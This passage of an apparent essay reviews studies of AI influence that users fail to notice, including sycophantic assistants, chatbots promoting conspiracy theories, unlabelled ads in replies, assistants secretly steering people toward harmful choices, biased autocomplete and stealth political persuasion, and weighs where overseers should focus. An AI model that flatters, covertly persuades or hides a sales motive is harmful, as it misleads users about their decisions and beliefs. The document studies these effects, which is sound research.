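Experiments can show what users would have thought of a different reply, which ratings of real conversations cannot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how often 11 assistants approved of what users had done or planned to do, and found that on average they did so 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the assistants took the poster's side in 51% of them.

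They then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot approved of what the person had done, and the other disapproved. People who talked to the approving version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies higher in quality, and were 13% more willing to use it again. In two other experiments, about 1,600 people read replies to imagined disputes. The effects on how right they felt were larger, and the increases in quality ratings were similar.

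Participants often described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest. They could see that it agreed with them, but many seem to have taken this as an impartial judgement. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser more objective.

One experiment compared warm, human-sounding replies with neutral, machine-like ones. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Tone is easy to notice, so if users complained about a gushing assistant, a developer could make it sound more sober without stopping it from telling people that they had done nothing wrong.

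The lack of a neutral version is an important limitation of the study, which compared only approval with disapproval. The researchers found that people often took a neutral reply as approval. Participants may therefore have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. This distinction matters less for training because RLHF depends on the difference between two replies' scores, so an honest reply that annoys people can lose to a sycophantic one they find merely acceptable. But the experiments covered only one exchange or conversation and measured what people intended to do. Someone who followed the advice and lost a friend might rate it differently a month later.

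### A chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories

People can also give better ratings to a chatbot that deliberately misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

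Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more highly on several measures:

| Rating | Promoted the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial to collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Gave new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Unbiased to biased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. Yet when the researchers checked the chatbots' factual claims with another AI system, 26.5% of the claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them. The less accurate chatbot got higher marks for its arguments and was considered no more biased. A second experiment, using GPT-4o with its normal safeguards, found the same pattern in the ratings, although the difference in trust was less certain. (One sentence in the paper, which pools all four experiments,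 says that the chatbot arguing against the theories got the better ratings. This contradicts the abstract and the results of the first two experiments, so it may be a mistake.)

Costello and colleagues suggest that the chatbot promoting the theory may have seemed friendlier because people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so arguing against one meant challenging their judgement. The novelty of the chatbot's claims may also have helped. In the formula's terms, the pleasure came from agreement and novelty, and people had little chance of noticing the false claims during the conversation.

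After participants learned that the chatbot had misled them and another conversation corrected its claims, their belief fell below its starting level. But they had rated the chatbot before the correction, as users usually would when giving a thumbs-up.

The experiment shows that these ratings would have favoured the wrong chatbot if a developer had used them as a reward. But it does not show that RLHF produces chatbots that promote conspiracy theories, because the researchers instructed these chatbots to persuade and did not train any of them on the ratings.

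### The flattery that people noticed

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o looks like a counterexample to the argument, because users' ratings helped to train it and people still noticed the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, reports that users complained that the model was obsequious. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version for all users, which took about a day.

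The episode refutes a strong version of the argument, that training on approval produces only influence people never object to. But the approval formula does not imply this, because p and r can change. A compliment may be pleasant the first time and irritating when it appears in every reply. As the flattery became stronger and more frequent, more people would have noticed and minded it.

This may also explain why trial users gave good ratings but the public reacted badly. Someone rating a single reply might enjoy the praise. After several days of it, or after seeing screenshots of the model praising other people's terrible ideas, the same person might decide that the praise was worthless. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first post about the episode, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT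 change over time.

Complaints are also user feedback, so in this case feedback corrected a problem it had probably helped to cause. But this happened only because the change was very conspicuous. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and so had not announced it prominently. If it had been that subtle, the company might have received no reaction except the favourable trial ratings. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that milder sycophancy can persist. Assistants from several companies sided with people whom others judged to be in the wrong, and participants in the experiments preferred to be treated this way.

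It is also unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI's early assessment named other possible causes, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations and more recent training data. The company still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Both could be right, because a thumbs-down often identifies a fault, but a thumbs-up may reward a response whose faults the user missed.

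Developers can also reduce sycophancy without a public outcry. Anthropic says in its summary of the research on Claude conversations that sycophantic behaviour has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared. Developers can achieve such reductions by measuring sycophancy directly, the kind of oversight the argument recommends.

### Whether users want to defer

A more basic objection is that the ratings may reflect what users want, and people who give a thumbs-up to an assistant that makes decisions for them may want it to do so. According to Anthropic, users in the conversations it studied took an active part and were not passively manipulated. They asked what they should do, requested complete messages to send, and usually accepted the results with little resistance. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

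They also argue that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Children follow their parents' guidance, and patients rely on doctors who know more than they do. Losing a skill need not be harmful either. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still get where they want to go. On this view, deferring is harmful only when it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them away from their own values.

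In the approval formula, v includes any pleasure a tactic gives, such as relief at handing over a tiresome decision. An assistant that chooses a restaurant for an indecisive couple may influence them a great deal and still deserve a good rating. An overseer therefore cannot conclude from a good rating alone that the influence was harmful, and treating every popular form of influence as suspicious would make assistants worse.

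But wanting advice is different from wanting to be misled by it. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought the sycophantic chatbot was objective, so they had not knowingly chosen flattery over an impartial opinion. Some Claude users asked for messages and sent them, then regretted it because the messages did not express what they wanted to say. The users who adopted false beliefs did not know they had been misinformed, so their continued satisfaction cannot show that they had agreed to it.

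A rating cannot distinguish between these cases. The saver may be happy to let an assistant choose the account, and would probably give it a thumbs-up for doing so, but that does not mean they have agreed to let it leave out the withdrawal charge.

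## How often people notice AI influence and how much it changes them

The saver's thumbs-up does not show whether they noticed the assistant's influence or whether the assistant changed their decision. Researchers have to measure the two separately, because people can notice a tactic that doesn't affect them and miss one that does.

### Tactics people flag and tactics they accept

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven chatbot conversations, each with a different manipulative tactic. For each one, people compared a reply that used the tactic with a neutral reply. They said which they preferred, whether they saw anything manipulative, how they felt about it and who was responsible.

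People readily flagged replies that broke strong norms, such as when the chatbot claimed authority it did not have or engaged in sexual role-play. They also tended to notice apparent bias, sales motives, intrusions on privacy, overconfidence and unsupported agreement. They were more likely to miss politeness, flattery and long-windedness, or to see them as ordinary chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement.

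Flattery and unsupported agreement can be hard to tell apart, so people's reactions may depend on how obviously a reply lacks reasons. The assistant that called the saver's plan disciplined also explained the interest rate correctly. Based on these findings, many people would probably see nothing wrong with its reply.

People did not always object to a tactic they recognised. Most people resisted tactics they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted some of these tactics, or even preferred the replies that used them, because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. Reactions to website designs were similarly mixed.

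With only 34 participants, the study cannot show how common these reactions are. Participants also saw each tactic beside a neutral reply, which probably made the tactic easier to spot than in ordinary use, where people see one reply at a time. The study did not test whether the tactics changed anyone's beliefs or decisions.

### Advertisements slipped into replies

A sales motive can be hard to spot when the product fits the conversation. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot for *GenAI Advertising* that resembled ChatGPT and worked advertisements into its answers. The system identified the topic of conversation, inferred the person's interests and personality, and chose a relevant product from a list of 6,556. Someone who asked for general travel ideas might get a detailed itinerary for Japan because a Japanese tourism organisation was advertising.

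The researchers gave 179 people a version of the chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Of the people shown labelled advertisements, 49% noticed no advertising. People often saw that the chatbot mentioned particular products but didn't think of these mentions as advertisements. Very few clicked on the label, and several asked the chatbot about its advertising instead.

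People found replies with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. When the advertisements were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once they knew what the chatbot was doing, they described this kind of advertising as deceptive, manipulative and predatory. A developer who trained the chatbot on people's first impressions would have kept the unlabelled advertisements despite these objections.

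The experiment provides less evidence about whether the advertisements worked. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that many participants thought the AI had affected their decisions. But Nisbett and Wilson found that people often misjudge what influenced them, and the experiment compared opinions of the chatbot, not purchases.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

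Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, measured whether people noticed an AI's influence and how much it changed them. They gave 233 people three imaginary decisions, either about money, such as which product to buy, or about personal problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after discussing them with an AI assistant.

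One assistant tried to help. Another had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option. A third had a similar hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, urgency and guilt-tripping.

| | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (money) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (personal) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
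| Found the assistant helpful (money) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful (personal) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive (money) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive (personal) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money decisions, including 35.8% for the helpful assistant.)

The manipulative assistants had a large effect, but most people still found them helpful and few mentioned a hidden motive. In decisions about money, people were more suspicious of the manipulative assistant with the list of tactics than of the one without it, but they did not make harmful choices more often. This fits the idea that people can complain more about a conspicuous tactic even when it is no more dangerous. But each group had only about 40 people, so the difference in suspicion between the two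 manipulative assistants could be due to chance.

The assistant with the list also mostly chose pleasant tactics. In personal conversations, it tried to make people feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt in 5.1%. Nobody had trained it on these users' ratings, so a model can favour pleasant tactics even without that training.

The researchers did not ask people directly whether the assistant had a hidden motive, so more may have suspected one than said so. The effect on real decisions could be smaller, since nobody risked money. The comparison with the helpful assistant also combines two harms, because people with a manipulative assistant received bad advice and missed good advice. In decisions about money, 31.7% of people switched to the best option after talking to the helpful assistant, compared with about 5% for either manipulative assistant.

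### Autocomplete that changes opinions

A writing tool can influence people without conversing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

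Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested this further in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested pro-test phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. A second group wrote without help, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

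People who used the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The tool had a stronger effect than the list, so the new arguments alone do not explain the change. About 30% of the people who used the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance. People then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. The opinions of those who saw biased suggestions shifted towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

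Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and a majority completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. They could read every suggestion but did not notice the effect on their opinions. This strongly supports premise 1, at least over a short period. The experiments did not show whether the new opinions lasted for weeks or whether repeated use would strengthen them.

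*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) investigated why writers miss the influence. Nineteen people wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant, then discussed recordings of their writing sessions in interviews. Suggestions usually appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had finished thinking of ideas. Writers then spent much of their effort judging and developing the AI's ideas instead of coming up with their own. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

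The researchers also analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that a topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after they accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. A writer could therefore reject the assistant's words but still write about its idea. This may help explain why attitudes shifted among people who accepted no suggestions.

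Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that one biased model could shift a whole population's opinions if enough people used it. For that to happen, people would have to encounter its bias in everyday use, not just in an experiment that assigns them the topic.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In everyday use, a chatbot built to change people's political views would have to wait for politics to come up, or raise the subject itself and risk being noticed. Waiting is a form of stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot slips persuasion into a conversation that someone is having for another reason. In overt persuasion, the conversation is openly about changing the person's mind.

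*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared hidden and open AI persuasion in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

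By the end of the eight weeks, the stealth chatbot had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If opinions follow a bell curve, stealth persuasion would move someone from the middle to about the 51st percentile, and an overt conversation to about the 64th.

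The true effect of stealth persuasion could be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier opinions could shrink it. Even the largest effect within that margin, a little over 0.1 standard deviations, would be about a third of the effect of one overt conversation.

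The autocomplete experiments found a much larger shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which would be almost half a standard deviation if people's answers had a standard deviation of about one point. But those participants spent the whole task on the topic and answered the survey right afterwards. Kalla's experiment is better evidence of what would happen if a chatbot company secretly tried to change its users' politics, because people used the chatbot for eight weeks and the topic came up only when it fit naturally into the conversation.

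Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots cannot force users into overtly persuasive conversations. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. A lack of reported cases is weak evidence about stealth persuasion, because people are unlikely to report influence they didn't notice. Kalla's experiment avoids this problem because it compared the attitudes of randomly assigned groups, which could have revealed a change that nobody noticed.

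### Why overt AI persuasion works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of how much AI can change people's views in an overtly persuasive conversation. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

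The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with a non-political chat | AI's lead over them |
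|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before each one, it did no better than the coached debaters. The conversations still had about as many turns as those with the unrestricted AI. The limits changed both length and speed, so the result does not show which mattered more.

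The AI was more persuasive than people typing messages, but it may not be more persuasive than every other format. In an experiment with 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video.

### Why stealth and overt persuasion differed

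People may simply have encountered very little of the stealth persuasion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* points out that a message can persuade people only if they receive it and then accept it. If stealth persuasion affects only the people it reaches, its average effect is:

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those people

The average effect of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that the arguments reached about 9% of the group and moved those people by 0.36, as much as an overt conversation did, or that they reached half the group and moved those people by about 0.07. Kalla's three groups received different kinds of persuasion, but the experiment did not randomly vary how often the policy came up. Exposure is a plausible explanation, but it still needs a direct test.

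If limited exposure was the main obstacle, stealth persuasion could work better for some other purposes. A political persuader has to wait for users to raise one topic, but Tang and colleagues' advertising system could choose a product to suit almost any topic. Similarly, an assistant that endorses users' plans has an opportunity to influence them whenever they mention one. Kalla's small average effect may therefore not apply to these cases, though neither shows that the influence would be large.

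Some of the effect may also have faded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of a persuasive AI conversation remained after a month. An argument someone encountered in the first week of Kalla's experiment could have lost much of its effect by the eighth, whereas the overt conversation came at the end. Researchers have measured fading after overt persuasion, but the effects of repeated stealth persuasion might fade differently.

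Stealth may limit how much a chatbot can say. Someone who asks for help with a household budget might accept a remark about taxes but would probably notice an essay on tax policy. Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment suggests that this limit explains only part of the difference between stealth and overt persuasion. The unrestricted AI shifted agreement by about 14 points, and an AI restricted to shorter, slower replies shifted it by nearly 10. The restriction therefore removed about 30% of the effect, while Kalla's stealth persuasion was about 90% weaker than the overt kind. The restricted AI could still devote the entire conversation to its argument, which a stealth persuader cannot do.

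Writing an argument oneself may make it more persuasive. Williams-Ceci and colleagues partly tested this by comparing autocomplete with a list of the same kind of arguments, and autocomplete had the stronger effect. Dolan reports that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the biased arguments more readily in mind. The experiments could not separate these explanations. Writing could help explain why autocomplete did better than Kalla's stealth chatbot, but Kalla's overt group was persuaded without writing an essay.

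Firm opinions can also make people harder to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots argued about policy from a particular set of values without telling users. People with strongly held views, especially those at ideological extremes, were more likely to resist or to become more convinced of their original position. But firm opinions cannot explain the gap within Kalla's experiment, because random assignment should have made opinions about equally firm in each group, and the overt conversation still changed many of them. A lack of firm opinions could help explain the large effects Sabour and colleagues found, since people had little reason to be attached to an option in an imaginary decision.

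AI's effect on political attitudes may also be a poor guide to its effect on purchases. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Someone choosing between unfamiliar funds may have no opinion to defend and may be looking for advice. However, everyone in this experiment had to choose a fund, so the result is weak evidence of how a sales pitch would perform if the chatbot had to wait for an opening over eight weeks.

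A small change in people's attitudes does not guarantee an equally small change in their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

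The opposite can also happen. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write mock social media posts. Chatbots that promoted a theory increased people's belief in it but had little effect on their posts, while chatbots that argued against a theory had a large positive effect on the posts. Researchers would need to measure purchases and other actions directly to learn how stealth persuasion affects them.

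Kalla's overt conversation differed from the stealth persuasion in its timing, its focus on the policy and the amount of argument people encountered, as well as in its openness, so the result does not show that hiding an influence makes it weaker. To isolate the effect of secrecy, an experiment would have to give two groups the same arguments in the same conversation and tell only one group that the AI was trying to persuade them. Research on warnings comes close to this and suggests that knowing about the persuasion can make it less effective.

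### Whether warnings protect people

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a short warning before they talked to a persuasive AI. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

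In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against people's initial opinions, or in a random direction if those opinions were near the middle of a 100-point scale. Across both experiments, people who weren't warned moved about 8.4 points towards the AI's position. Warnings reduced this movement by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%).

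Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take. This gave them no clear extra protection, so most of the protection seems to have come from the general warning. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall. This matters because a warning that made people distrust everything would also stop them from benefiting from good advice.

Other attempts to inform people have failed:

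| What people learned | What they were doing | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| The writing tool was biased (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Writing an essay with autocomplete | No reduction, whether they learned this before or after writing |
| The chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the choice (Greubel and colleagues) | Choosing between two funds | No reduction |
| AI can have motives and present information selectively (Orchinik and Rand) | Discussing politics with a chatbot | Reduced by about half |

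Telling people only that AI wrote a message may not help either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points. Labels naming AI or a human expert as the writer made no difference to that shift, even though most participants believed the labels. Such a label identifies the writer but gives no reason to think the message is one-sided.

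Orchinik and Rand's warning did give such a reason, and research has found that people often resist when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the people choosing funds knew about the bank's interest and followed the chatbot anyway. They may have known too little about the funds to judge its advice, whereas people discussing housing or family values could draw on their own opinions and experience. No experiment described here compared the same warning across these tasks, so this explanation is untested.

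The writing task may also have made the warning harder to use. In a conversation, people can treat the AI's argument as an opponent's and look for flaws. A writer who pauses for two seconds and sees a useful phrase is trying to finish an essay, so they may reject the phrase but still develop its idea. By the end, the argument may feel like their own. Williams-Ceci has suggested that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased suggestions, while people are writing. This is worth testing, although even with a label in Tang and colleagues' chatbot, about half of people didn't notice its advertisements.

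Even the successful warning left about half of the influence in place. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes right after the conversation, so their experiments do not show whether the protection would last, or whether people would start to ignore a warning they saw every day. They also studied political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the warning might work differently against false factual claims. It might also reduce the influence of accurate advice.

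Correcting specific claims after the fact worked in Costello and colleagues' experiments, and it may protect people better than telling them a tool was biased. A correction gives people something to replace the false belief with, but someone first has to find the error. The saver's assistant made no false claim, so a useful correction would have to include the withdrawal charge.

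## Whether unresented influence deserves more oversight than resented influence

The saver's assistant may do harm that nobody will ever report. But overseers have limited time, and they still have to decide whether to investigate it before dealing with the companion chatbot that begs people to stay. The argument's conclusion is about where their time does the most good, and it can be false even if all four premises are true.

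### The value of overseeing a tactic

The value of working on a tactic is roughly:

value = harm × share that user feedback leaves uncorrected × chance that oversight fixes it − cost

Harm is the damage the tactic would do if nobody corrected it, counting both how many people it reaches and how badly it affects each of them. Resentment affects the share of harm left uncorrected. For example, if complaints and bad ratings remove four-fifths of the harm, the share is 0.2. Cost covers the overseer's time and any side effects of the remedy, such as warnings that clutter every reply. An overseer with a fixed budget can use the formula to compare projects that take about the same amount of work.

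A tactic that nobody resents has an uncorrected share close to 1. But working on it still achieves little if it does little harm or the overseer cannot fix it.

How likely a tactic is to be fixed depends on the remedy. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, instructing a chatbot to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Telling users about the influence has less consistent results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion, but warnings and labels had no significant benefit in a shopping experiment described below. An overseer who can change the model is therefore probably better placed to fix a tactic than one who can only require a notice.

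### Two illustrative calculations

The dark pattern experiment with the fake identity-theft plan can show how the formula works. Mild tactics raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points and aggressive ones by 30.6. Suppose these gains measure harm, and that user feedback removes 10% of the harm from mild tactics, leaving 13.05 points. The table shows what remains of the aggressive tactics' harm if feedback removes various shares of it:

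| Share of aggressive harm removed by feedback | Mild harm left | Aggressive harm left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.1 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| 57% | 13.1 | 13.2 |
| 80% | 13.1 | 6.1 |

Aggressive tactics remain the larger problem unless feedback removes more than about 57% of their harm. Nobody has measured how much it removes, and the 10% figure for mild tactics is invented.

The calculation also assumes that every extra acceptance does equal harm, that the two kinds of tactic are equally common, and that overseers could fix either with the same effort. The result depends heavily on how common each kind is. If mild tactics were twice as common as aggressive ones, the threshold would fall from 57% to about 15%. If they were more than 2.35 times as common, they would do more harm even if feedback removed no aggressive tactics.

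Feedback can also turn an aggressive tactic into a mild one. A company that received complaints about the countdowns and the trick question might delete those screens and keep the preselected button. The complaints might then stop, but the mild version would still raise acceptance over a neutral screen by about half as much as the aggressive one did.

The second calculation uses the two effects from Kalla's field experiment, 0.034 standard deviations for stealth persuasion and 0.36 for one overt conversation. If a company used stealth persuasion on everyone, the total shift would equal that from having one overt conversation with about 9% of people, since 0.034 ÷ 0.36 = 0.094. If fewer than 9% of people would ever have such a conversation, stealth persuasion would produce the larger total shift.

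This assumes that harm is proportional to the average shift, that both shifts last equally long, and that feedback corrects neither. If people's objections prevented half of the harm from overt persuasion, the break-even share would rise to about 19%. The estimate of 0.034 is also too uncertain to rule out zero, and if the true effect were zero, stealth persuasion would do nothing however many people it reached.

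In both calculations, the result depends heavily on reach. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that this is true of online content generally, because widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

### Influence that does no harm

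Most influence that people fail to notice may be harmless or even good for them. An assistant that explains compound interest changes what a saver believes, and the saver has no reason to mind. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that language models' replies contained more persuasion than human replies on Reddit about the same topics, but the models' most common techniques relied on information.

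Information can also improve people's beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) investigated why talking to an AI makes people less likely to believe conspiracy theories. Without an instruction to persuade, the AI supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, and belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the instruction. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers this kind of result good news because it suggests that evidence and argument are what change people's minds.

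Even sycophancy sometimes has little effect on opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people had spoken conversations with GPT-4o about a contested social and political topic. The model was sycophantic in nearly all of them. This affected how people felt about the conversation, but not whether they changed their minds. Cheng and colleagues did find that approval made people surer they were right, but their participants were discussing their own quarrels, where approval is more relevant to whether they were right.

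The formula already accounts for harmless influence, because correcting something harmless has no value. An overseer should not rank tactics by how few people notice them. A tactic that relies on information isn't necessarily harmless. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate.

When most unresented influence is harmless, finding the harmful kind takes more work. Suppose one unresented tactic in a hundred is harmful, and a test catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Someone will have to check every tactic it flags, and about 85% of them will be false alarms. Complaints about resented tactics include false alarms too, but users have already done some of the sorting by choosing what to complain about.

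### The greater strength of overt persuasion

How much more overt persuasion changes people than stealth persuasion does depends on what the persuader wants, so even a tenfold gap in one case wouldn't necessarily mean that overseers have their priorities backwards. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a case where the persuader never has to wait for the subject to come up. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book, which they would receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and they promoted these books in five different ways.

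The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table gives the average score across everyone.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
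| Placed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, consistent with the objection, but it still had about half the effect of the version with the warning and labels, with both measured against neutral placement. Concealed promotion to everyone would therefore have the same total effect as openly labelled promotion to about half of shoppers. That break-even share is far higher than the 9% in Kalla's political experiment.

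Only 22.3% of the people who used the most effective chatbot reported any bias, even though nobody had told it to hide anything. People who used any of the chatbots were also more satisfied than people who used the search engine. So people don't always notice and resent strong influence, and an overseer who looked only for deliberate concealment would miss the most effective chatbot.

### Users who cannot leave

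Premises 2 and 3 assume that resentment has consequences, but people often have to put up with tactics they resent. A Jotwell review of Luguri and Strahilevitz's article gives the example of websites that ask people to accept all cookies. The "accept" button is the most eye-catching option and often blocks the page, while refusing can mean going through several confusing screens. So many sites do this that leaving one achieves little.

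A companion app can have a similar hold over someone who is lonely. The people who told De Freitas and colleagues that the begging message would make them want to quit were only imagining receiving it, and had no relationship with the chatbot to lose. A person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may hate the plea and still stay. If feedback removes none of the harm from aggressive tactics, the harm remaining from them in the first calculation is more than twice that from the mild ones.

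One argument for giving unresented influence more oversight is that resented tactics at least attract attention. Journalists, courts and consumer groups can act on complaints, so an overseer may achieve more by spending time on a tactic that everyone else has ignored. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes a comparable problem in public health, where attention tends to settle on the individuals at highest risk even when a small change for the whole population might prevent more illness.

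This reply works only if somebody acts on the complaints. Cookie prompts have annoyed people for years and are still common. Where users can't leave and no other body has intervened, the overseer should probably deal with the resented tactic first, especially as the complaints make it easy to find.

### Paternalism and consent

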